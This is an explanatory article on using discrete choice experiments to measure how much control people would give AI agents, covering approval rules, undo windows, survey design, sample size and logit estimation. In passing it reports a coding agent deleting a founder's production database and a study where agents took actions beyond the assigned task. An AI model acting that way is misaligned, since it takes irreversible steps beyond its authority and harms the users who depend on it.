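# Can choice experiments predict how much control people will give AI agents?

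## What is measured and what it should predict

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options described by the same features but with different values. Researchers infer from these choices how much each feature matters to respondents. The method is common in economics, transport planning and market research. Researchers now also use it to learn how much control people would give AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things.

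Suppose a respondent in a choice experiment picks an agent that must ask before it spends money whenever the survey offers one. Later she gets an agent with the same rule to do her household shopping. It asks her to approve washing powder, cat food, and a substitute when the cat food is out of stock. After a week she switches the prompts off.

Her survey answers did not predict this, and the reason matters. She may have overstated her caution because her answers had no consequences (researchers call the difference between hypothetical choices and the matching real ones hypothetical bias). Or the questionnaire may not have specified how often the agent would ask, so she imagined one prompt a week and got six a day. That would be a flaw in the question rather than in her answer. She may have changed her mind after watching a week of correct orders, in which case both choices were sound when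 she made them. Or she may still want a say over large purchases, but the settings menu offered only all prompts or none.

### Stated and revealed preference

Economists call a preference stated when they infer it from what people say or choose in a hypothetical question, and revealed when they infer it from choices whose consequences the chooser bears. *Exploring women's preferences for birth settings in England* describes this as the difference between asking "What would you do?" and "What did you do?" The shopper states preferences when she picks options in the survey and reveals one when she changes the settings.

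Treating a user's revealed preference as her true one is reasonable up to a point, since she has to live with whatever the agent buys. But her choice also depends on which options the product offers and how it presents them. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, some approval prompts have an "Always allow" button, which stops later prompts for the actions it covers. A user who presses it to get rid of the prompt has made a choice with real consequences, though she may not have thought much about which future actions she was approving.

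Defaults, the settings that apply unless the user changes them, raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions of the company's coding agent would start without routine permission prompts on several paid plans. Users on those plans who worked without prompts before that date had normally chosen to, but those who did so afterwards may only have kept the default.

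Doubts about stated preferences date back to the method's beginnings. In 1931 the psychologist Leon Thurstone proposed asking people how many pairs of shoes they would need with six hats to be as satisfied as with eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019) recount in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* that the economists Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch objected because they doubted that answers given outside a market could predict behaviour in one. Most economists did not pursue the idea for some forty years. Market researchers then developed surveys that asked people to rank a product's features by importance and rate the values each feature could take, but the answers did not reliably predict demand. The modern version dates from 1983, when researchers introduced menus that mimic a purchase. In an example from Ben-Akiva and colleagues, respondents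 choose one paper towel product from a menu that lists each product's price, number of sheets, absorbency, strength when wet and brand.

A question about agents could read: "Imagine that you want an agent to do your weekly shopping. Agent A asks for your approval before every purchase, which takes about ten minutes of your week. You can cancel any order within a day. Agent A costs $10 a month. Agent B buys anything under $50 without asking and takes about two minutes of your week. You cannot cancel its orders. Agent B costs $5 a month. Would you choose Agent A, Agent B or neither?"

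The attributes are the approval rule, the time, the right to cancel and the price, and "before every purchase" is one level of the approval rule. A single answer shows little because A and B differ in four ways, so each respondent normally answers several questions in which the researcher has recombined the levels. If people choose the agent that asks until it costs $8 more than the other, the researcher can infer that being asked is worth roughly $8 to them. The option of choosing neither agent also matters. *Using discrete choice experiments to measure preferences*, a paper on health policy, suggests that a "no choice" option may be relevant for a drug that is not yet available, and an agent that nobody has used is in a similar position.

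Choice experiments can measure demand for a product that nobody sells, when there is no customer behavior to observe. Carson, Louviere and colleagues (1994) name this use in *Experimental Analysis of Choice*, and add that experiments also help with existing products because attributes often vary too little in market data. If every shopping agent on sale asked before every purchase, usage records could not show how many people would prefer a $50 threshold. If only one company offered the threshold, a comparison of its customers with its rivals' could not separate the effect of the approval rule from the effects of brand, price and model quality. An experiment avoids both problems because the researcher sets each attribute independently.

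The argument is weaker for agents than for something wholly new, because people already use products with several of the approval rules. Researchers can look for revealed preferences about those rules. Choice experiments are most needed for rules that no company offers yet, but nobody can check those forecasts until one does.

### The forms control can take

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define an AI agent in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* as a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward goals a user has specified. In their account, an agent is more autonomous the more work it does between the points where a person is involved. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and they describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant,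 approver and observer. This scale is useful shorthand, but it is too coarse for a choice question because a user can have a lot of one kind of control and none of another.

How much control a person gives an agent depends partly on the goal they set. "Keep the kitchen stocked" leaves much more for the agent to decide than "buy the items on this list from this shop". *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents interpret vague instructions, so they have more discretion over how to carry them out than older automated systems with fixed workflows. Two people who choose the same permission setting may therefore have given their agents very different amounts of control.

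Next, the user may approve a plan. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores a project and proposes changes, but normally makes no edits until the user accepts the proposal. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that a user who accepts the proposal also chooses whether to approve each edit individually or let the agent proceed without routine prompts. Approving the plan and approving the actions are separate decisions, and the survey option "the agent checks with you first" does not distinguish them.

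An approval rule determines which actions need the user's consent before the agent takes them. OpenAI lists four possible settings for connected apps: ask about everything, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, or take all supported actions without asking. Its examples of actions that may need more review include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, compares an approval rule to a program that the user writes and the agent runs, because the user sets it once and it then applies to many actions. An agent that does not ask the user for approval may still be supervised. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and a respondent might well accept this but refuse an agent with no supervision.

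The user may be able to interrupt the agent while it is working. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) distinguish interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user takes control of the task directly. Both depend on timing. The French company Mistral warns in its documentation page *Safety and approvals* that a stop button is not guaranteed to work, and that users should treat an action as done if it has already reached an outside system.

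The remaining form of control is undoing an action, which is easy for an edit to a draft and impossible for a message that somebody has read. Wang and colleagues describe a company founder who learned that a coding agent had deleted his production database only after it had finished. He could no longer approve or interrupt the deletion, so the outcome depended on whether he could reverse it. Product designers already link approval to reversibility. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that should ask for confirmation before actions that are hard to undo or that create a financial or legal commitment. The same link probably exists in people's preferences, since a shopper who can cancel any order within a day has less reason to approve each one. If a survey doesn't mention the right to cancel, respondents will make their own assumptions about it.

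### Delegation, trust, adoption and advice

Delegation means letting an agent decide or act in one's place, but researchers use the word inconsistently. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) distinguish delegation from consultation, in which a person seeks suggestions but still makes the decision. In their experiment, though, they count a participant as delegating whenever she accepts the AI's output instead of acting independently. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) follows Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit in treating even the decision whether to act on outside advice as delegation.

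Under either usage, a traveller who likes an AI's hotel recommendation and books the room herself can count as having delegated. This is too broad for predicting permission settings, because she gave the system no authority to act. People can also delegate without following advice, as when she dislikes the recommendation, names another hotel and lets the agent book and pay for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes three forms of assistance: consulting an AI, having it draft something and letting it act. A study of agents needs to separate at least these three.

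Trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, contrast it with reliance, which is observable behaviour, and note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. For example, an employee may have little trust in an agent but have to use it because the firm has moved all travel booking to it. People may also trust an agent and choose not to delegate to it. Someone may be sure that an agent would write a good letter of condolence and still want to write it herself. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, allowed for this in a survey of US adults by asking about loss of fulfilment separately from trust. Cost can also be a reason not to delegate to a trusted agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) observes that for high-consequence tasks in critical domains, the expense of monitoring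 an AI may make a human the cheaper choice.

Adoption is the decision to use an agent at all. A programmer who uses an agent every day and approves every command it runs has adopted it but delegated little. Someone else might let an agent book a holiday without any approvals during a trial subscription, then never use it again. Subscriber counts are therefore a poor measure of how much control users have handed over, and a five-point trust scale is a poor guide to which setting a respondent would choose. It helps to use "stated willingness to delegate" only for survey answers and "delegation" only for what people do.

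### Four prediction targets

Whether the survey predicts behaviour depends on which of four things a study of the shopping agent is meant to predict.

| Target | Question for the shopping agent | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of designs | Is a $50 threshold more popular than approval of every purchase? | The order in which real users choose the designs |
| Share of users | What percentage will run the agent with prompts off? | Usage records under the same menu and default |
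| One person's behaviour | Will this respondent switch the prompts off? | Survey answers linked to the same person's settings |
| Change with experience | How will settings move over the first months? | Repeated observation of the same users |

Success at one of these does not imply success at another. Suppose a survey predicts that 70% of users will prefer the threshold and 30% approval of every purchase, but the real split is 55 to 45. The survey ranked the two options correctly, so a company that could build only one version would have built the more popular one. But the predicted shares were off by 15 percentage points, which is a serious error for anyone who needs to know how many purchases will go through without human review. Accurate shares don't guarantee a correct ranking either. When three designs have shares of 35%, 33% and 32%, an error of two points on each can put them in any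 order.

A ranking also depends on whose preferences go into it. Carson and colleagues describe a person who knows computers from work and has strong preferences among three brands, but does not want one at home. He would readily rank the brands even though he will never be part of the market for home computers. Surveys about agents face the same risk with respondents who have firm views on approval rules but would not use an agent under any of them.

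A survey can correctly predict the share of people who will make a choice and still be wrong about many individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents say they would keep the prompts on, and exactly 60 of the same 100 later do so. If what people do is unrelated to what they said, the survey will be right about only some 52 of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), hardly better than a coin toss. In the worst case, all 40 who said they would switch the prompts off keep them on, and the survey is right about only 20 people.

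A model can also predict most individuals correctly and still get the share wrong. If 5% of users switch the prompts off, a model that predicts "keeps them on" for everyone is right about 95% of users, but it estimates the share without prompts at zero. Someone worried about unsupervised agents would learn nothing from that model.

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, a 2021 review, counts hypothetical bias as only one component of external validity, which is how well a study's results hold outside it. The distinction matters because preferences can change with experience. The shopper answered the survey before she had any experience, so she may have described her first day accurately and still had no way of knowing how she would feel after forty prompts. Usage records can also hide such changes. The share of users without prompts can stay level for months while as many people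 switch them on as off. In a fast-growing product, a steady influx of beginners can hold down the overall share even as every individual user hands over more control.

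## Designing choice questions about control

Health economists have written much of the practical guidance on choice experiments, and most of it applies to AI agents with little change. The researcher finds the attributes, sets their levels, combines them into questions, works out how many questions and people the study needs, gives respondents a way to refuse, and runs a pilot. But control is hard to describe, and some mistakes in describing it can't be detected from the data.

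In a hypothetical example, a user gives an AI agent a destination, dates and a budget, and the agent finds and books a flight and a hotel.

### Attributes and levels

Researchers normally choose attributes by reading the literature and then talking to people. Of the 27 studies in the review *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, 22 used earlier literature and nine used interviews. In *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, Szinay, Cameron and colleagues (2021) began with 14 factors that might lead people to download an app for quitting smoking. They kept five that had mattered to interviewees and that could be measured and shown in a question: price, developer, star rating, description and images. They advise using fewer than ten attributes and say five to seven is usual.

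For the travel agent, an interviewer might ask people to describe their last trip and say where they would have wanted to step in. One person might insist on seeing the price before the agent pays, while another might not mind as long as he can cancel. Earlier research can supply attributes that interviewees don't mention. For example, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied the permission decisions that about 200 people in the US made for agents. Access to personal data could also be an attribute of the travel agent. If the researcher leaves it out, the questionnaire should say that all the agents see the same data.

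A missing attribute is hard to detect afterwards. If the questionnaire never mentions cancellation, respondents who assume that they can cancel will accept an agent that acts alone, and the researcher will conclude that they place little value on approval. Their choices will look orderly, and only an interview or a comment box would reveal the assumption. Helter and Boehler (2016), in *Developing attributes for discrete choice experiments in health*, warn that results from an inappropriate set of attributes may mislead decision-makers. An unnecessary attribute is easier to spot because respondents skip it and its estimated effect is close to zero, although the estimate is also close to zero when respondents consider an attribute and don't care about it.

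The travel agent has four attributes:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Approval rule | Asks before every action; asks only before spending; acts alone and reports afterwards |
| Undo window | None; 24 hours |
| Errors per 100 bookings | 1; 5 |
| Monthly price | $5; $15; $25 |

Levels need to be far enough apart to matter and still believable. Reynolds, Popova and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete choice experiments*, point out that small differences between levels can hide a real effect. If the two error rates were 1 and 2 per 100, many respondents would ignore the difference, and the researcher might report that people don't care about accuracy. If the price range is too narrow, some respondents choose the agent that asks every time even when it costs $25 a month and the other costs $5, and the researcher learns only that approval is worth more than $20 a month to them. Szinay and colleagues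 surveyed 34 people before settling their ranges for price and star rating.

The range of an attribute's levels also affects how important it looks. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) described investments with an estimated return of either 3% or 21%, so their finding that returns mattered more than control holds for that gap. Control might well have mattered more if the returns had been 9% and 11%. Szinay and colleagues cite evidence that attributes with more levels also appear more important, so a narrow lead for the travel agent's approval rule (three levels) over its undo window (two) would be weak evidence that people care more about the rule.

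At the middle approval level, the agent needs approval before spending money. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other ways to decide when approval is needed, based on how sensitive the data are, how large the consequences are or whether anyone can reverse them. Respondents immediately understand "before spending", but the rule lets the agent email the hotel or share a passport number without approval.

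### From 36 profiles to twelve questions

The levels combine into 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 possible agents, or profiles, which make 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs. A full factorial design includes every profile, so the researcher can estimate the effect of each attribute and every interaction between attributes, but it quickly becomes impractical as attributes and levels are added. *Public preferences for preventative dental care* had six attributes, which gave 1,728 profiles and 1,492,128 pairs, and used 24 of those pairs.

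Some of the travel agent's 630 pairs are not worth asking about. In 126 of them, both agents have the same approval rule, but one is better on at least one other attribute and worse on none, so almost everyone will choose it. Another 72 pairs also have the same approval rule but involve a trade-off between errors, undo window and price. The researcher mostly needs the remaining 432, in which the approval rules differ.

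An orthogonal design is one of two common ways to pick a subset of questions. Its attributes vary independently, and each level appears equally often. It requires no guesses about what people want, but it can waste questions on pairs with an obvious answer. If a researcher departs from it carelessly and the agents that act alone nearly always cost $5, the researcher cannot tell whether respondents liked the autonomy or the price, and both estimates will have large standard errors.

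An efficient design lets attributes correlate somewhat so that the estimates are more precise. The researcher supplies rough guesses of the effects, called priors, and software searches for the set of questions with the smallest D-error, a number that summarises how uncertain the estimates will be. Szinay and colleagues used small priors with the expected signs for their pilot. For the main study, they used the pilot's estimates as priors and allowed for the uncertainty in them, which makes the design Bayesian. With reliable priors, an efficient design needs fewer respondents than an orthogonal one.

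For the travel agent, the researcher can safely assume that people dislike errors and high prices. It is much less certain whether they like the approval rule, since some people would pay to have the agent ask and others would pay to stop it asking. The prior for approval should therefore centre on zero with a wide spread. If the researcher confidently assumed that everyone likes approval, the software would tend to pair the agent that asks with high prices, and the researcher would learn little about people who want fewer prompts.

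The design must also allow researchers to estimate interactions between attributes. Szinay and colleagues estimated only the separate effect of each attribute because they had no evidence of interactions between features of health apps. An interaction is likely for agents, since an undo window makes approval less necessary. A researcher who ignores it will get one average value for approval that is too low for agents without an undo window and too high for agents with one, and the standard output will not show the error. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 27 choice experiments, found that only ten reported which effects their design could identify.

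Most studies ask each person between 7 and 16 questions, and Szinay and colleagues give 18 as a feasible limit. The travel study could use 24 pairs, split them into two blocks of twelve, and randomly assign each respondent to one block. Each approval rule can then appear eight times per block and each undo level twelve times. Reynolds and colleagues explain that this balance matters because the effect of a level that appears in only one block can be confounded with differences between the people who answered it. If respondents tire, the attributes will explain their later answers less well than their earlier ones. Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026), in *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*, checked for this in a study of control over business agents by re-estimating their model on each person's first six answers, and the results held.

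### Sample size

The most common rule of thumb comes from the market researcher Bryan Orme. As Assele, Meulders and Vandebroek explain in *Sample size selection for discrete choice experiments using design features*, it sets the minimum number of respondents at

N = 500 × L / (J × S)

where L is the largest number of levels of any attribute, J the number of options per question (without "neither") and S the number of questions per person. For the travel agent this gives 500 × 3 / (2 × 12) = 62.5, or 63 people. To estimate interactions, L becomes the largest product of two attributes' levels, here 3 × 3 = 9, and the minimum rises to 188. Even that is low. Orme advised researchers to at least double his minimum, according to *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch*, which would mean 376.

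Assele and colleagues propose a different rule, 150 choices for every parameter in the model. The approval rule has two parameters. The undo window, error rate and price have one each, if each extra dollar of price has the same effect. The interactions of approval with the undo window and with the error rate add two each, which brings the total to nine. Nine parameters require 150 × 9 = 1,350 choices, or 113 people making 12 choices each.

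Neither rule takes into account how large the effects are, which matters a great deal. A more exact formula is

N > ((z₁ + z₂) × s / b)²

where b is the expected effect, s its standard error with a single respondent, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the significance level and on how sure the researcher wants to be of detecting the effect. Because the effect is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the sample. Assele and colleagues tested the rules on 5,199 simulated designs and found that all of them could fall far short when the smallest coefficient was below 0.2. In the standard model, a coefficient of 0.2 turns an otherwise even choice into one of about 55 to 45.

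Effects of that size occur in research on control. Paimann and colleagues had 107 respondents, more than the 62.5 required under Orme's rule. But the option to stop or pause the agent raised the probability of choosing a design by only about five percentage points, and the result just missed the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.0502). A near miss like this is not evidence that people don't care about stopping an agent. A comparison between groups, such as people with and without experience of agents, needs an adequate sample in each group.

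### The option of no agent

Many choice experiments force respondents to pick one of the options. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, a systematic review, warns that this may overstate their willingness to accept trade-offs. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, cite research showing that people who would rather choose none of the options tend to choose at random or take the safest one. For the travel agent, the safest-looking option is usually the one that asks before every action. Forced choices could therefore exaggerate the demand for approval by including answers from people who would never use an agent.

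An opt-out solves this, but a refusal does not show which agent the person liked better. Veldwijk and colleagues gave 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes nine choices between lifestyle programmes with an opt-out and the same nine without. About a fifth opted out every time. Less educated respondents opted out more often, as did those who saw the opt-out in the first half of the questionnaire, which suggests that some people refused because the choice was hard. On average, 54% chose a programme when they could refuse. One revision of Orme's rule divides the required sample size by the share of choices that are not refusals, so a 46% refusal rate would nearly double the number of people needed (1 / 0.54 ≈ 1.85).

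In a two-step question, respondents first choose between the two agents and then say whether they would use the one they chose. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* used this format because people may pick a direct opt-out merely to save effort. However, *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* reports that the second step may itself encourage refusals, and cites a suggestion to ask the two kinds of question at different times. The two-step format still suits a study of the travel agent because it records both which approval rule people prefer and how many would use an agent at all, and the researcher needs to know both.

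A complete question could read:

> Imagine you can use an agent to book your trips. You give it a destination, dates and a budget, and it finds and books one flight and one hotel. Both agents below see the same data about you and send you a report right after each booking. You can switch them off at any time. If a booking is wrong and you cannot cancel it, you pay for it.
>
> | | Agent A | Agent B |
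> |---|---|---|
> | Approval | Asks before every action (about 8 requests per trip) | Acts without asking (no requests) |
> | Undo window | None | 24 hours, with a full refund |
> | Errors, before you check anything | 1 in 100 bookings | 5 in 100 bookings |
> | Price | $15 a month | $5 a month |
>
> 1. Which agent would you choose, A or B?
> 2. If you could also keep booking your trips yourself, would you do that or use the agent you chose?

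The agents are called A and B because a brand name would bring the company's reputation into the choice.

### Pilot and attention checks

A pilot shows whether people understand the question and supplies priors for the final design. Szinay and colleagues changed the order of their attributes after a pilot with 49 people showed that respondents tended to ignore the last two, which also had the most text. They note that as few as 30 responses may give usable priors. Instead of running a separate pilot, *Patient preferences for conservative treatment of shoulder pain* used the first 10% of its data to update the design.

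A few pilot interviews in which people think aloud are worth doing. Veldwijk and colleagues held three, partly to learn how patients understood the opt-out. For the travel agent, the interviewer could ask what "asks only before spending" means and whether it covers holding a seat for free. Some researchers may want to use a language model as the pilot sample. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tests whether models that adopt the persona of a survey respondent can replace people in choice experiments. Simulated respondents are useful for finding errors in the survey software, but researchers also need to learn from the pilot where real people get bored or misread a row.

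To detect inattention, researchers often include a question in which one option is worse on every count. *Medical Brain Drain* reports that 5 of 544 medical students chose such an option, and the researchers excluded those students. In the travel study, both agents in this question must have the same approval rule. One might offer a 24-hour undo window and 1 error for $5, and the other no undo window and 5 errors for $25. If the approval rules differed, researchers could exclude people who were paying attention but had strong views about prompts.

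Another check is to repeat a question later in the survey. Szinay and colleagues did this but kept the respondents who changed their answer, because the random utility model treats choices as partly random and so allows for inconsistent answers. A person who finds two agents almost equally good may well switch between them. It makes sense to run the analysis with and without the respondents who fail the checks, and to report both results. Schaap and Bosse ran both analyses and got similar results.

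### Competence, authority and liability

A questionnaire can follow all of this advice and still describe control badly. If it leaves out the error rate, for example, some respondents may assume that an agent acts alone because it is good enough to do so. This is a reasonable guess, and some experts define autonomy in a similar way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists task performance as one of three ways to measure autonomy, alongside the agent's role and the user's role. Other respondents may assume that an agent that never asks for approval is careless. In both cases, the estimated value of approval includes a guess about accuracy. It is unclear how often people make such guesses about agents, but Schaap and Bosse make a related criticism of research on aversion to algorithms, where some studies gave no details of the algorithm's accuracy or gave unequal information about the algorithm and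 the human expert.

The researcher can fix this by stating the error rate and varying it independently of the approval rule. The researcher must also say when the errors are counted. A rate of 5 wrong bookings in 100 could be measured before the user checks them, in which case approval is useful because she may catch some, or after, in which case the rate already accounts for any she caught. The travel question counts errors before the check because that is closer to what the user of a real product faces. The value of approval then includes both catching errors and any wish to have a say for its own sake, which experiments with real outcomes can separate. To find out whether respondents were guessing, the researcher can hide the error rate from a random part of the sample and see whether agents that act alone become more or less popular.

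Researchers also tend to combine several kinds of control in one attribute. In Schaap and Bosse's "control" condition, participants had the final say over an investment and could also refuse permission to transfer the money, while in the other condition they had neither power. A preference for control could therefore come from wanting to choose the investment or from wanting to protect a bank account. No statistical method can separate these motives because the two powers always changed together. Feng and colleagues' five user roles also combine several kinds of control. Their operator does the high-level planning and decides when the agent acts, whereas their observer has only activity logs and an emergency off switch.

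Sometimes an attribute's label is broader than what respondents see. Paimann and colleagues included an attribute called "human accountability and decision-making", but its high level differed from its low level only by a warning message on recommendations with low confidence. They therefore measured the effect of the warning message, which provides little evidence about how people would react if they became responsible for the agent's decisions.

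It helps to list who sets the goal, who chooses the flight, who books it, whose consent the booking needs and who can overrule it, and then to change one of these at a time. In the travel question, the user always sets the goal and the agent always chooses and books the flight, so only the need for consent varies. The introduction says that both agents send reports, because if only the agent that "acts alone and reports afterwards" did, the options would differ in reporting as well as consent. A researcher who also wants to know whether people would let the agent choose the flight needs another attribute.

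Respondents will also make assumptions about liability. If someone believes the company pays for any mistake she did not approve, she has a reason to prefer the agent that never asks. Her assumption is plausible, since *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) places accountability for the most autonomous agents on the organisation that delegates authority to them. The travel question fixes liability by stating that the user bears the cost. A researcher who expects companies to compete on guarantees could instead make liability an attribute, with the levels "you pay" and "the company pays".

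Reversibility needs its own attribute because, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, it depends on the action and the cost of undoing it, not on who authorised it. A non-refundable ticket is still non-refundable if the traveller approved it. A 24-hour undo window could mean a full refund or a voucher, and it is worth little to a traveller who only hears about the booking the next day. If the questionnaire leaves these details out, two respondents with the same preferences can give different answers, and the undo window will seem to matter less than it does.

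### Inexperience and repetition

Many respondents have never used an agent and have to imagine one from a table. Reynolds and colleagues, discussing how to describe faces, note that people interpret verbal descriptions differently and find it harder to imagine what they have only read about. With agents, this is likely to make respondents answer erratically and rely heavily on price, the one attribute everybody knows. Paimann and colleagues dealt with the problem by showing respondents prototype screens of an agent that helps a logistics employee load trucks. They also recruited only people who already used AI at work, and acknowledge that their results apply only to such people.

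*From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) presents a survey platform on which AI models turn each profile into a short story or picture. Stories are easier to imagine than tables, but a model might describe the agent that acts alone as sleek and confident, and respondents would then react to a detail the researcher didn't mean to test, so the researcher has to read every text before using it. A short practice trip is probably better for the travel study. Respondents would handle the eight requests from one agent, see the same trip with an agent that asks only before spending, and then read the report from an agent that acted alone. The researcher should also ask about previous experience and compare beginners' answers with those of experienced users. Scripts that warn respondents about hypothetical bias may also help, since *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari,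 Asioli and Nayga) reports that they work best for unfamiliar goods.

The last problem is that a respondent chooses an agent once, but a user has to answer its requests on every trip. If the agent asks before each of 8 actions per trip, a user who travels every two weeks would answer 26 × 8 = 208 requests a year. If it asks only before spending, she would answer 52, one for each flight and hotel. The questionnaire should therefore give the number of requests, and it can also convert error rates into errors per year. Over 52 bookings, 5 errors per 100 means two or three a year, and 1 per 100 means about one every two years. Because the number of requests depends on the approval rule, the estimates will combine the wish to have a say with the annoyance of interruptions. A larger study could separate them by offering agents that ask for the same approvals one at a time or all together.

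Still, reading about 208 requests is different from answering them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers a template for a more realistic test. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. One group approved or denied every action, and another wrote four standing rules in advance. For a third group, a model had allowed eight actions and left participants to decide the other ten, which included all seven that went beyond the assigned task.

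The travel study could borrow this set-up by randomly assigning each respondent an approval rule for several simulated trips and asking the choice questions before and after. If respondents who handled every request then want fewer, their first answers rested on a poor idea of what approval involves. The researcher should also record how long respondents spend on each request and whether they notice a booking with the wrong date, since someone who approves everything within a second has kept very little control. The change in answers will probably be smaller than the change in real use, because people paid for half an hour of approvals have more reason to be patient than travellers who have used the agent for over a year.

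## Estimating what control is worth from the choices

The travel survey yields thousands of choices. One respondent chose to pay $15 a month for the agent that asks before spending rather than $5 for the one that acts alone, while another did the opposite. To estimate the value of control from these choices, the researcher needs a model of how people choose. The usual one goes back to the economist Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972).

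### The random utility model

A random utility model assumes that every option gives a person some amount of utility and that she picks the option with the most. The researcher can observe only part of it:

U = V + ε

V depends on the attributes in the question. The other term, ε, covers everything else that affects the choice, such as a hotel booking that went wrong last year or a row the respondent misread. Because the researcher doesn't know ε, they can only calculate the probability of each choice.

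Psychologists already had models of this kind, but they treated choice itself as random. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), McFadden treated each person's choice as determined and attributed the randomness to what the researcher cannot see. Both interpretations lead to the same formulas, but they have different implications for whether someone will make the same choice again. A person who picked the agent that acts alone will probably want it again next month if ε stands for a lasting taste, but may not if it stands for a lapse of attention.

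V is normally a weighted sum of the attributes, and the weights are the coefficients that the researcher estimates. For the travel agent, suppose they are:

| Feature | Coefficient (invented) |
|---|---|
| Asks before every action | 0 |
| Asks only before spending | +0.3 |
| Acts alone and reports afterwards | −0.6 |
| 24-hour undo window, for the agent that acts alone | +0.5 |
| Each dollar of monthly price | −0.05 |

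Being asked about everything has a utility of zero because it is the reference level. Only differences in utility affect a choice, so the researcher has to fix one level and measure the others against it. The zero does not mean that people place no value on being asked about everything. The error rate is left out because all the agents compared below make equally many errors, so it does not affect the differences between them.

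### From utility to shares

To get probabilities, the researcher must assume something about ε. McFadden's choice was the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve in which the chance that ε falls below any number x is exp(−e^(−x)). Suppose the unobserved utility of option i happens to be x. Option i then beats option j if ε for option j is below x + Vᵢ − Vⱼ, and the chance of that is exp(−e^(−(x + Vᵢ − Vⱼ))). If the unobserved terms are independent, the chance that i beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. Averaging the product over all possible values of x gives a simple result, the logit formula:

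Pᵢ = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + … + e^(Vₙ))

When the three approval rules are offered at the same price with no undo window, the exponentials are 1, 1.350 and 0.549. Dividing each by their sum, 2.899, gives predicted shares of 34.5% for the agent that asks before every action, 46.6% for the one that asks only before spending and 18.9% for the one that acts alone. Adding an undo window to the agent that acts alone raises its V to −0.1 and changes the predicted shares to 30.7%, 41.5% and 27.8%.

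In a real study the coefficients are unknown, and the researcher estimates them from the choices by maximum likelihood. For example, a respondent might choose between an agent that asks before spending, at $15, and one that acts alone, at $5. With the coefficients in the table, V is 0.3 − 0.75 = −0.45 for the agent that asks and −0.6 − 0.25 = −0.85 for the one that acts alone, so the respondent has a 60% probability of choosing the agent that asks. The probability of the observed answer is therefore 0.60 if she chooses that agent and 0.40 if she doesn't. The software multiplies these probabilities across all the answers and searches for the coefficients that maximize the product.

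Some options have a value that the listed attributes do not explain. "Keep booking your own trips" has no approval rule or subscription price, so the researcher gives it its own coefficient, called the alternative-specific constant. *Public preferences for preventative dental care* treated its "neither" option this way. The shares above leave the constant out because they describe only people who use one of the three agents. Raising the constant by 1 would multiply the odds that someone books her own trips, rather than using any particular agent, by about 2.7, but would not change the logit split among the agents. In a market, constants also include the effects of brand loyalty, habit and defaults. A survey that mentions none of these cannot measure them, so researchers often adjust the constants when they calibrate a model to observed behaviour.

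### Willingness to pay

Moving from an agent that acts alone to one that asks before spending raises utility by 0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.9. Each extra dollar in the monthly price lowers utility by 0.05, so a price increase of 0.9 / 0.05 = $18 a month would exactly offset the gain. This is the willingness to pay for keeping approval over spending. If the agent that acts alone has an undo window, the difference in utility shrinks to 0.4 and the willingness to pay falls to $8, so the right to cancel replaces more than half the value of approval. By the same calculation, people would on average pay $6 a month to have the agent ask only before spending instead of before every action.

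The $18 is a ratio of two estimates, so its uncertainty comes from both. Suppose the 0.9 has a standard error of 0.1, the 0.05 has a standard error of 0.005, and the two are uncorrelated. The Delta method, which Hess, Daly and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Statistical significance in choice modelling*, combines the relative errors of 11% and 10% into one of about 15%. The standard error is then about $2.70, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly $13 to $23. This interval reflects uncertainty about the average, not how much people differ from one another.

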